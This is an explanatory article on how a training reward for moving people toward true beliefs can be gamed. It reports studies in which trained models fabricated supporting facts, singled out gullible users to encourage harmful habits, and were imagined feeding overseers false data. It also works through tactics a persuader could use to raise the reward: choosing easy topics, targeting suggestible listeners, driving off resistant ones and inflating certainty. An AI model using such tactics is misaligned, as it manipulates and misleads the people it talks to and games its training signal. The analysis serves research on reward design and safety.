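# How a reward for moving people toward true beliefs can be gamed

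## What the reward pays for and how it is computed

Large language models, the software behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking participants to rate a statement before and after they talk with a model instructed to argue one side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind in which models weakened belief in conspiracy theories and moved political opinions as effectively as expert consultants did.

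A developer can turn the same two surveys into a training signal called a truth-shift reward. The developer picks statements whose truth is already settled, lets the model talk with people about them, and rewards the model when a person ends up closer to the right answer than they started. Sometimes this will reward teaching. But the developer computes the reward from the difference between two survey answers, and a model can increase that difference without improving anyone's understanding.

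Few published experiments use such a reward. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with a reward that combines the correct answer and a prediction of what people will decide. Most work trains or tests persuasion toward a position that the experimenter assigned, so conclusions about the truth-shift reward are often inferred from those experiments.

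### From two surveys to a training signal

The trainer first gives each statement a truth label, which is the answer the trainer will treat as correct when computing the reward. For example, the statement "most of a tree's dry mass comes from the air, not from the soil" is labeled "true", since trees build their wood mainly out of carbon dioxide. If the trainer is mistaken and the label is wrong, the same procedure rewards leading people into error.

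Next, the listener, the real or simulated person the AI is talking to, reports a credence, which is how likely they think the statement is to be true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Surveys often use a slider from 0 to 100. Jones and colleagues gave participants 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and asked them to choose an answer and rate their confidence. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes and answered again. In a training run, the persuader, which is the AI being trained, takes the adviser's role.

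The advisers in that study were fixed models following a prompt, so they did not learn from their successes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained the persuader. It plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and a second language model plays the juror. After each of three exchanges, the juror outputs a probability of conviction. The reward is the last probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a juror that started at 0.1, a hundred training steps raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of their two main persuaders. The prosecutor always argues for conviction, so this is a reward for persuasion. It would become a truth-shift reward if it measured movement toward the truth label instead of toward conviction.

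In the family of methods that Wei and colleagues used, the persuader holds several conversations from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares each conversation's reward with the group's average. Suppose four conversations about the tree produce gains of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35. The average is 0.15, so the last conversation is 0.20 above it and the others are below it. The algorithm then makes the persuader more likely to produce text like the last conversation and less likely to produce text like the other three.

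Subtracting the first survey keeps the trainer from rewarding the persuader for receptiveness it did not create. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, where they train a persuader against a simulated listener. A listener who starts and ends at 0.95 has learned nothing about the tree, but rewarding the final credence alone would still give the persuader a high score. The subtraction makes no difference when every conversation in a group starts from the same simulated listener at the same credence, because comparing each reward with the group average cancels the starting credence. It matters with real people, because nobody can have the same first conversation four times and the trainer has to compare different people who started at different credences.

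### Three formulas for the same move

Let p0 be the listener's credence before the conversation and p1 the credence after it. The simplest reward is how far the credence moved toward the label. The other two formulas come from forecasting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train models that predict news events. The Brier score penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, while the log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. To turn either into a truth-shift reward, the trainer scores p0 and p1 and subtracts the first score from the second.

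| Reward | Label "true" | Label "false" | Move from 0.40 to 0.60, label "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gain | p1 − p0 | p0 − p1 | 0.20 |
| Brier gain | (1 − p0)² − (1 − p1)² | p0² − p1² | 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 |
| Log gain | ln(p1/p0) | ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) | ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405 |

Had the label been "false", the same move would have cost the persuader 0.20, 0.20 and 0.405.

The linear and Brier gains are equal here only because the two credences add up to 1. For a true statement, the Brier gain is the linear gain multiplied by (2 − p0 − p1). Moving a listener from 0.10 to 0.20 gives the persuader a reward of 0.10 on the linear formula, 0.17 on Brier and 0.69 on log, while moving one from 0.80 to 0.90 gives 0.10, 0.03 and 0.12. The Brier and log formulas therefore reward the persuader more for moving someone who is badly wrong. *ToMAP* (2025), which describes a persuader trained on changes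 in a simulated listener's agreement, does the reverse and gives more weight to gains when agreement is already high, on the grounds that it is then harder to raise. The weighting determines which listeners are worth the persuader's effort.

The log gain, ln(p1/p0), is undefined if a listener drags the slider to 0, so a truth-shift reward would also need to keep probabilities away from the ends of the scale. Turtel and colleagues did this in their forecasting work by keeping all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

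If the trainer surveys the listener after every message, then for all three kinds of gain, the gains from each message sum to the gain from the first survey to the last. A persuader therefore earns nothing extra by lowering the listener's score in order to raise it again. Liu and colleagues note that their turn-by-turn reward has the same property.

Under a truth-shift reward, the persuader receives the reward but the listener states the probability, whereas in forecasting the same model does both.

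### Why use a truth label

A reward for persuasion alone is the same whether people move toward true beliefs or false ones. In the quiz described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders steered some people toward correct answers and others toward incorrect ones, but their job was the same in both cases. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can promote conspiracy beliefs, which earlier chatbots had helped to reduce. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that where additional training made models more persuasive, it tended to make their claims less accurate.

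The trainer also cannot count on listeners to favor true claims over false ones. Jones and colleagues found that when participants received no feedback on their answers, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive, and they found only limited evidence that arguing for the truth gives a persuader any advantage.

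User approval is the other obvious target, and the usual one. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that training on people's reactions should not be expected to produce truthful systems by default, because people notice immediately that a statement is witty or appealing but need time to check whether it is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training on user feedback among the factors that could make AI content more persuasive, and describes growing evidence of manipulative effects through sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Approval can even conflict with usefulness. Shu and colleagues cite an experiment on decision aids in which people gave the worst ratings to the design that helped them most.

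The truth label corrects only one of these faults, by setting the direction in which the listener's belief has to move. Conversation with a model can make people more accurate. In the experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from 0.56 to 0.69 after participants talked with one. A reward that rises when people become more accurate and falls when they become less accurate is closer to what a developer wants than one that rises in both cases.

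There is some evidence that a truth-directed objective does not always produce better results than rewarding persuasion. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) staged debates between two models that had read a short story, with a third model that had not read it as the judge. They refined the debaters' instructions over 20 generations, selecting for winning in one version and for helping the judge reach the correct answer in the other. On new questions, the strategies selected for winning led the judge to the right answer at least as often as those selected for helping. However, a debater who invents something faces an opponent who has read the same story, while a lone persuader faces only the listener, who usually knows less than it does. The result is therefore probably stronger evidence for the value of an opponent than for the safety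 of rewarding persuasion.

### Four things the number stands for

Suppose the listener's slider on the tree question goes from 40 to 60. The trainer has observed only a reported answer, but would like to conclude that the listener's belief changed too, so that they would now bet differently outside the survey. It would be better still if the listener held the belief for good reasons, knowing that leaves take in carbon dioxide and that the carbon ends up in the wood. The aim is presumably to improve later judgement, so that when someone asks a week later whether a potted tree uses up its soil as it grows, the listener can work out that it hardly does.

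Each of these can change without the next. People sometimes move a slider to be agreeable. They can come to believe a true thing because the assistant sounded confident, and they can follow an explanation about trees without being able to apply it to a flowerpot. A listener who was already at 0.95 may also learn for the first time why the statement is true, yet the persuader receives almost no reward. Shu and colleagues make a similar criticism of two earlier systems, which chose explanations to steer people toward a target decision. In their reading, those systems did not help people decide better on their own.

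Reward gaming means raising the measured reward without achieving what the developer meant it to track. A conversation games the truth-shift reward if it moves a person's reported answer toward the label while leaving their belief, reasons or later judgement unchanged or worse. How much counts as gaming depends on what the developer wants. A developer who only wants people to hold the right belief about trees today would count fewer conversations as gaming than one who wants people to reason better about plants.

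The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people make it a target. In ordinary conversations, a slider that moves toward the truth may be a fair sign that somebody explained something. But training reinforces whatever moves the slider, and explanation is only one way to move it. Turtel and colleagues mention research on over-optimisation which found that, for reward models in general, raising a proxy score need not preserve the behaviour the trainer cared about.

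A persuader can game the reward without intending to cheat. In the group of four conversations above, suppose that the one with a gain of 0.35 contained an invented statistic about tree growth. Because that conversation scored 0.20 above average, the update reinforces everything in it, including the statistic. To test for intent, Wei and colleagues extracted fabricated claims from their prosecutor's speeches and asked the model that had made them whether each was an accurate fact about the case. The model accepted some of its own fabrications as true, and later versions of it were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same false claims. They conclude that the fabrications came partly from deception and partly from error. The reward was the same for both. Their experiment based the reward on an assigned side, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that, and a truth-shift reward should reinforce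 a falsehood in the same way whenever it happens to support the label.

### Two earlier ideas

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, also rewards arguments for changing minds, but without a truth label. It trains one model to predict what a person will answer at the end of the procedure and another to write arguments, which is rewarded for how far each argument moves that prediction in either direction. The models take turns until no argument moves the prediction, and the developer then keeps only the predictor. The hope is that the stable prediction matches what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument, much as a price settles when traders have no news left to exploit. Hubinger compares this to Katja Grace's older scheme for buying truth from a liar, which pays the liar for each change of mind. Paul Christiano had judged that scheme untenable because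 a liar who plans ahead would reveal information in tiny pieces to collect more money. Hubinger's reply is to train the arguer to maximize only its reward for the current step. A signed reward removes one version of the problem. If a listener goes from 0.40 to 0.60, back to 0.40 and up to 0.60 again, the movements total 0.60, but a linear signed reward counts only the net gain of 0.20. Hubinger also concedes that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. A truth label would not fix this, because a false argument can support a true conclusion. The proposal has had little testing. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version without the reinforcement learning step, and *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to groups of models and claims that trading gives them an incentive to contribute truthfully.

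The other idea comes from research on when a learning system gains by changing the beliefs of the people who train it. This research uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for an agent's decisions, its reward and the rest of the world, and arrows for cause and effect. If a path of arrows runs from a decision through some variable to the reward, the agent may gain by controlling that variable. Tom Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams in 2021 to analyse agents that tamper with their own reward, assuming that what the humans wanted stayed fixed. A later extension drops that assumption and lets the agent's actions change what the humans believe, which gives the agent a reason to manipulate people in several designs that had looked safe. In its example, an AI runs a company for shareholders who would give up some profit if they learned how much the company pollutes,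 so the AI can protect its present goal by feeding them false emissions data. One remedy is to train a fresh model on each round of human feedback, so that the model that influenced people never receives the resulting reward. The extension is a semi-formal sketch without experiments. Its remedy also has no obvious counterpart here, because a truth-shift reward deliberately rewards the persuader for changing beliefs. A diagram of that reward would need at least two paths from the persuader's message to the listener's answer on the second survey, one through the listener's reasons and belief and one that bypasses them, and both lead to the same reward.

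## Choosing easy questions and easily moved people

A persuader that can influence which statement it discusses, or with whom, can raise its average reward without getting any better at explaining. Suppose the trainer surveys a listener on ten settled statements, lets the persuader bring up any of them, and computes the reward from the one they discussed. In two of four conversations, the persuader explains where a tree's mass comes from and gains 0.05 and 0.10. In the other two, it brings up the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which the listener was unsure of but accepts at once, and gains 0.30 and 0.35. The average gain is 0.20, and both conversations about the tree fall below it, so the update makes the persuader less likely to bring up trees.

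The persuader has deceived nobody, and the listener now holds a correct belief about Australia, but the average gain depends on which statements the persuader chooses. If statements like the one about Canberra always yield 0.30 and statements like the one about trees always yield 0.05, a persuader that splits its conversations evenly averages 0.175. One that spends nine in ten conversations on the easy kind averages 0.275, which is more than half as much again, although the gain on each statement is unchanged. A trainer who recomputed the average with the original even split would get 0.175 again.

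A persuader can favour easy questions and easily moved people even without a list to choose from. It can drift toward a neighbouring subject, or drop a hard one after a single message. It can also bore a resistant listener until they leave before the second survey, which removes a failed conversation from the average. The trainer may also select easy questions by filling the list with statements that are easy to look up. For example, statements about capital cities can be labelled from any atlas, and few people mind being corrected about them.

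Forecasting tournaments face the same problem. Organisers usually grade forecasters with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they actually believe. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) points out that these rules score only the forecasts people submit and don't account for which questions they chose to answer. Someone who takes only questions with nearly certain outcomes will have an excellent Brier score, so the scoring gives forecasters no reason to take on hard questions.

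### Listeners who move easily

People also differ in how they respond to argument. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) recorded beliefs repeatedly during conversations with language models and found that the human participants fell into two clusters according to how they updated. A persuader that recognised early which cluster someone belonged to could focus its effort on the people whose reported beliefs would move.

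Some training environments already give persuaders practice at recognizing how a listener resists persuasion. Liu and colleagues assign each simulated listener one of four kinds of resistance, including a firmly held conviction, a position tied to the listener's identity, and dislike of being pressured. They hide the assignment from the persuader, which has to infer it from the conversation. This is meant to teach the persuader to adapt its approach, but a persuader with some choice of listener could use the same skill to avoid the difficult ones.

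Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the closest evidence from a trained model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit they wanted to indulge. Some simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and did not reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to identify them and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

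The reward in that experiment was approval, and the model could choose how to treat each user but not which users it got. Another language model had also written the hints about gullibility, and real people may not reveal theirs so clearly. Still, the experiment shows that training can produce a model that distinguishes a small group of exploitable people from everyone else, even when only the reward encourages it to look for them. A truth-shift reward would presumably encourage the same discrimination wherever some listeners are more easily moved than others. An average over all users could easily hide it, because 2% of conversations have little effect on a mean.

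### Starting points and scoring rules

Which listeners earn the most reward depends partly on the formula. The table compares three people who each move 0.20 toward the right answer on a true statement. The last column adds a pass mark, which gives a reward of 1 when a listener crosses from below 0.5 to above it, −1 when they cross back, and 0 otherwise.

| Move | Linear | Brier | Log | Pass mark at 0.5 |
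|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0 |

When credence in a true statement rises very slightly from p, the reward per unit of increase is 1 under the linear formula, 2(1 − p) under the Brier formula and 1/p under the log formula. At a credence of 0.05, those rates are 1, 1.9 and 20. At 0.80, they are 1, 0.4 and 1.25. For a false statement, the reward is for a fall in credence, and the same formulas apply with p replaced by 1 − p.

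The linear formula ignores where a listener starts, so the persuader does best with whoever moves furthest for a given effort. These may well be people who are nearly right. A few confident sentences of confirmation might move someone from 0.80 to 1.00, which earns the same reward as getting a firm disbeliever to 0.25, even though the person at 0.80 would probably have acted on the right answer anyway. The Brier formula removes most of this incentive, because a listener who starts at 0.80 can add at most 0.04 to the reward.

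The log formula can reward moving a firm disbeliever more than moving an undecided person. Suppose ten minutes of conversation takes a disbeliever from 0.05 to 0.10 and an undecided person from 0.40 to 0.60. The reward for the undecided person is larger under the linear formula (0.20 against 0.05) and under Brier (0.20 against about 0.09), but under the log formula the reward for the disbeliever is larger (0.69 against 0.41). A trainer who most wants to correct confident errors might be happy with that. Close to zero, however, the log formula gives large rewards for movements that mean very little. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 earns 1.61, the same as going from 0.20 to 1.00, and a listener can produce the smaller movement by letting go of the slider a few millimetres further along. Keeping probabilities above 0.001, as Turtel and colleagues do, prevents infinite rewards but still gives 2.30 for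 a move from 0.001 to 0.01.

The reward has a pass mark whenever the trainer counts right answers instead of credences, for instance by asking listeners to choose between "true" and "false". This makes people just below the mark much more valuable to the persuader than anyone else. Raising someone's credence in a true claim from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the full reward, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.45 earns nothing, although the second person has changed their mind far more. A persuader that can send only a limited number of messages therefore earns the most by ignoring people who are far below the mark or already above it.

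### People who would have moved anyway

Some people will give a better answer the second time even without a conversation. A survey answer reflects a belief plus some noise from things like a hasty reading of the question or a slip of the finger. People who give a very low answer are unusually likely to have had noise that pushed their answer down. When a surveyor asks them again, the noise is new, so their answers are closer to the middle on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

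To calculate the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 the population's beliefs average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the answers is then 400 + 100 = 500, and beliefs account for 400/500, or 0.8, of it. If both beliefs and noise are normally distributed, people who first report 20 have an average belief of 50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26, so they will report 26 on average when asked again. If the statement is true, a persuader that selected these people would earn an average linear gain of 0.06 even if it did nothing to change their beliefs.

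People who first report 80 will average 74 on the second survey, so in an unselected crowd the rises and falls cancel out. The spurious gain appears only when someone selects listeners by their first answer. A trainer might do this for a sensible reason, such as recruiting only people who hold a misconception. With the same figures, people who first report less than 50 average about 32 on the first survey and nearly 36 on the second.

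A pass mark makes the problem worse. Of the people who first report 45, about 38% would report 50 or more the second time even without a conversation, compared with fewer than 4% of those who first report 20. A persuader that chose listeners just below the pass mark would therefore appear to convert more than a third of them without having influenced them.

### Evidence from schools and job training

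Governments have used similar incentives for decades, and economists have studied how teachers and case workers responded. The pass mark has a close counterpart in the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that reached American classrooms in 2002. Under it, the authorities judged a school largely by how many of its pupils reached a fixed standard of proficiency. Chicago had introduced similar reforms in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) found in *Left Behind by Design* that after each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not for the least academically advantaged.

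The standards differed in difficulty between grades and years, so the researchers could compare that pattern under different pass marks. Their results suggest that it arose because teachers shifted attention toward whichever pupils were near the current standard, not because new teaching materials happened to suit average pupils. The schools did raise the scores of pupils in the middle, but they directed their effort according to the pass mark rather than need.

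The evidence on job training is more complicated. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a US programme for disadvantaged workers that began in 1982, operated through more than 600 local centres. States rewarded centres according to their trainees' employment and wages, measured when the trainees left the programme or 13 weeks later. A successful centre could add as much as 20 to 30% to its regular budget. Critics expected centres to practise "cream skimming", which *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) defines as choosing people who help to meet the short-run targets over those who would gain most in the long run.

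Selection affected the figures. In an analysis of Tennessee data that Heckman and colleagues review, 70.7% of participants found jobs. The analysts estimated that the figure would have been 61.6% if eligible people had taken part at random. Selection therefore accounted for about nine percentage points, though part of that reflects participants' own choices, because many eligible people never applied. A study of four centres examined each stage of participation separately and found signs of cream skimming at enrolment, where staff had the most influence. Among accepted applicants, those who were black, poorer, less educated or without a recent job were less likely to enrol.

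Staff did not always respond as the critics feared. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996) uses records of everyone who applied to one centre over two years, and found that case workers preferred the least employable applicants. It suggests that the targets worked against the case workers' wish to help people in difficulty. But Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the wider literature in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, and most of the evidence they found showed that such systems induced cream skimming and did not increase the average benefit of taking part. The single centre is probably an exception that shows how much depends on what the staff want.

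Choosing likely high earners, or cream skimming, made little difference to the programme's total benefit, judging by a randomised experiment at 16 centres. Researchers gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and denied it to others for 18 months. Nobody can observe what the same person would have earned both with and without training, so Heckman and colleagues assumed that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, and compared the two groups at each rank. For women, the effect was zero in the bottom fifth, positive and roughly constant from the 20th to the 90th percentile, and larger only in the top tenth. In a later chapter, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) say that cream skimming may even have made the programme slightly more efficient, and they treat the objection to it as one of fairness. Likewise, a persuader that seeks out receptive listeners might be unfair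 without reducing the total benefit, if those listeners learn as much as anyone else would have.

Heckman and colleagues also divided the participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and employment status, and estimated the programme's effect on each group. The groups that did well on the short-run targets mostly had not benefited more. In one comparison, each extra dollar of hourly wage at the end of training went with a further $465 of benefit over 18 months, but the standard error was $395 and the wage explained only about 3% of the variation between groups. Several of the other relationships were negative. One explanation they offer is that good training may encourage people to seek more education, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. With relationships this weak, a centre that chose people by the official targets was choosing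 almost at random with respect to who would benefit. If the immediate movement of a slider predicts lasting understanding no better than those wages predicted later earnings, a persuader that selects its listeners by expected movement will also be choosing almost at random with respect to who will gain lasting understanding.

### How a trained model differs from a job centre

JTPA rewarded the level of employment and wages, so centres had a reason to choose people who would have found work without them. A truth-shift reward subtracts the listener's first survey answer, so a listener who already knows the answer adds little to the reward. But the listener might have given a different answer later even without the conversation. Heckman and colleagues define a programme's effect by comparison with what would have happened to the same person without the programme. For the people who first reported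 20 in the example above, the later answer without a conversation would be 26.

Training methods that compare several conversations with the same simulated listener about the same statement also remove the incentive job centres had. A persuader gains nothing from being assigned an easy listener, because all the conversations being compared have that listener. The incentive returns if the persuader can choose the statement during the conversation, as with Canberra, or if the trainer uses real people and compares conversations with different starting points.

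Even when the persuader can't choose its listeners, the formula affects which listeners it learns to handle well. Suppose two conversations with a listener who starts at 0.05 end at 0.15 and 0.25, and two with a listener who starts at 0.80 end at 0.90 and 1.00. The Brier gains differ by 0.16 in the first pair and by 0.01 in the second, so the difference that drives learning is sixteen times as large for the first listener. Some algorithms divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which would make the two listeners count equally. Liu and colleagues do this for the part of the training signal that depends on how the conversation ends, but not for the part that depends on changes in belief from turn to turn. Two trainers using the same scoring rule can therefore, without intending to, produce persuaders that are good with different people, because they differ in whether they divide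 by the standard deviation.

Another difference is that case workers bring their own values to work. The bonus went to the centre's budget rather than to them, and in at least one place they kept helping the people they thought needed it most. Training, by contrast, changes a model's dispositions directly. Williams and colleagues began with a model that had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their settings, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The speed is less surprising given that they had built those settings so that bad behaviour would often get the highest reward. Even so, a trainer should not expect a persuader's initial good behaviour to withstand the reward as the case workers' values did.

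### Random assignment and control groups

The most direct remedy is for the trainer to assign statements and listeners at random, so that the persuader can't choose them. The trainer then computes the reward from the assigned statement, whatever the conversation was about. A persuader that is assigned a statement about trees but talks about Canberra will usually earn nothing. Random assignment also makes the average reward comparable between versions of the persuader, since each faces the same mix of statements and people.

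People can still leave before giving a second answer. In the JTPA job-training experiment, 41% of the men and 37% of the women who were given access to training never took part, and Heckman and colleagues had to adjust their estimates for this. If the trainer leaves out listeners who give no second answer, the persuader can improve its average by driving away those it cannot convince. Counting them as unchanged removes that incentive, but the persuader would still benefit when a listener whose credence in the truth had fallen left, because a negative score would become zero. The trainer could instead pay people enough that nearly all of them return, or score each departure as a moderate loss, though this penalty would give the persuader a reason to keep people talking when they want to stop.

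To correct for regression to the mean, the trainer needs a control group of people who take both surveys without the conversation. Suppose people who first reported 20 average 34 after talking with the persuader, an apparent gain of 14 points. If the trainer selected the control group in the same way, its members will average 26 on the second survey, so the conversation accounts for only 8 points. A precaution that doesn't require a control group is to select people on one survey and measure their starting credence on another. In the example, people who report 20 at screening will average 26 both before and after the conversation, provided that the noise is independent each time and the persuader has no effect.

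A control group cannot correct for a preference for easily moved people, because the persuader really does move them. The trainer needs to compare results for similar listeners. The JTPA system tried to do this with a statistical model that adjusted each centre's targets for the local economy and the characteristics of its participants. Here, the trainer could subtract the gain that a fixed reference persuader achieves with similar listeners on the same statement. How well this works depends on which characteristics the trainer has recorded. If the persuader can tell from someone's third message that they are suggestible, but the statistical model includes only their age and first answer, the persuader can still raise its reward by choosing suggestible people.

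Another comparison has the same persuader argue for the opposite conclusion. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes measuring "asymmetric persuasion", or how well a system convinces people of true things relative to how well it convinces them of anything. Choosing suggestible listeners or questions nobody cares about should raise both numbers, so it would do little to increase the difference between them. The measurement requires running a persuader that argues for falsehoods. A developer may accept that in a small test with a debriefing afterwards, but is unlikely to want it throughout training.

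### Who decides what matters

None of these measures ensures that the statements are worth discussing. A trainer could randomly assign a thousand questions about capital cities, use a perfect control group, and still produce a persuader that is extremely good at teaching capital cities. The trainer could weight the reward by importance, but the weights might have to be large. If trivia yields 0.30 per conversation and an important misconception yields 0.05, a persuader that can choose its topics will get more reward from the misconception only if its weight is more than six times that of the trivia. Weights of that size also multiply the noise in the answers and the damage from a wrong label. A few heavily weighted statements could then dominate training, and people are likely to disagree about how to label them.

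There is no neutral way to set the weights. A developer could weight statements by how often users ask about them, but that would favour statements about celebrities over statements about kidney disease. Experts could rank statements by the harm that false beliefs cause, but a doctor and an economist would produce different lists. JTPA had a similar problem. The law required centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, and Heckman and colleagues observe that benefit and need are different things. In practice, the states settled this conflict when they wrote the rules that turned results into money, and those rules varied widely. Whoever sets the weights in a training run would be making much the same kind of choice, probably with less public argument.

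Weighting also requires a ground-truth label. Forethought's 2026 essay *AI for AI for Epistemics*, on automating the development of tools that help people find out what is true, argues that a lack of ground truth will become one of the main obstacles as other parts of the work get easier. Forecasts are relatively easy to check because the event eventually happens or doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether a conceptual explanation has clarified something or only satisfied the listener. Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful without running into this problem, since existing models make generally sensible judgements. The problem arises when developers try to make a tool very good and can't tell whether it is improving.

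A truth-shift reward cannot be computed without a label for the correct answer, so a developer can train only on questions that somebody has already answered. This excludes much of what people would most like help with, such as whether a new policy will work or whether a moral argument is sound. It also excludes questions that have a definite answer nobody can yet obtain, such as Forethought's example of very long-run forecasts. A developer can hope that a persuader trained on settled questions will explain unsettled ones honestly, but the reward provides no evidence that it will. On an unsettled question, the persuader still has the trained habit of moving people toward a conclusion, but there is no label to check the conclusion against.

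The usual substitute is human judgement. Experts could label disputed questions, or say which explanations they found clarifying. Forethought warns that human judgement becomes relatively more expensive as machines take over the rest of the work. It also warns that people are poor judges in the moment of whether an idea has clarified anything, so rewarding what they find helpful could select for persuasiveness. AI judges are cheaper, but someone has to check them, and small errors in the first judges may grow as later systems learn from them. Either way, the trainer rewards agreement with the judges, including any mistake they share.

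## Pushing people past what the evidence supports

A persuader can game the reward by making the listener more certain than the evidence justifies, even when it can't choose the statement or the listener and the statement is labeled correctly. In the seventeenth century, Jan Baptist van Helmont grew a willow in a pot for five years. The tree gained about 164 pounds, and the soil lost about two ounces. Someone who hears only this has good reason to believe that the tree's mass didn't come from the soil, but much less reason to believe that it came from the air. Van Helmont concluded that it came from water.

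Suppose hearing about the willow would raise a careful listener's credence from 0.40 to 0.60. If the persuader tells the story so impressively that the listener goes to 1, the reward rises from 0.20 to 0.60 on the linear formula, from 0.20 to 0.36 on Brier and from 0.41 to 0.92 on log. When a statement is true, all three formulas give a higher reward the closer the listener's final credence is to 1, whatever evidence the listener has seen.

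When the label is "true" and the persuader knows it, the best final credence is 1, even if the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The Brier and log formulas don't prevent this, although they come from proper scoring rules, which forecasters use partly to discourage overconfidence. Under a proper rule, forecasters score best by reporting their actual credence, but only on average, over outcomes that could go either way. Here only one outcome is possible.

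### Raising confidence without adding evidence

Changing the wording of an answer is an easy way to make people more confident in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people read a model's answers to quiz and exam questions and estimated how likely each was to be correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and the length from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model.

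More confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence in the answers. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so the explanations left out information the models had about their reliability. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

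Later studies found mixed effects of explanations on confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations of an AI's answers, but they were no more accurate than after seeing the answers alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made no difference to confidence, but that people were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Expressing certainty therefore seems to raise confidence more dependably than giving explanations.

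None of these experiments trained a model to make people more certain, but a truth-shift reward probably would. Opening with a phrase such as "I am sure" tends to increase the gain even when the facts that follow are the same.

### A persuader that doesn't know the answer

Now suppose the persuader doesn't know the label and thinks the statement is true with probability q = 0.7. Let p be the listener's final credence. We can leave out the listener's starting credence, because subtracting it doesn't change which value of p is best.

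Under the linear score, the persuader receives p if the statement is true and 1 − p if it is false. The expected score is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

If the score is the probability the listener ends up giving to the correct answer, a persuader that is 70% sure of a claim expects to score 0.58 by leaving the listener at 0.7 and 0.70 by leaving them at 1. For a persuader with confidence q and a listener who ends at p, the expected score is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which rises with p whenever q is above 0.5. Even a persuader that is only 51% sure would therefore do best by leaving the listener completely certain.

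Under the Brier rule, the expected loss is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p².

If the listener ends at 1, this is 0.30. If they end at 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better. Multiplying out the general expression shows why:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The persuader can't change q(1 − q), which reflects its own uncertainty. It can only reduce (p − q)², which is zero when the listener's credence p equals q.

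| Listener's final credence | Expected linear score | Expected Brier loss | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −2.07 (capped at 0.999) |

The expected log score is also highest at 0.7, but it penalises certainty much more heavily. Without the cap, it would be minus infinity at 1.

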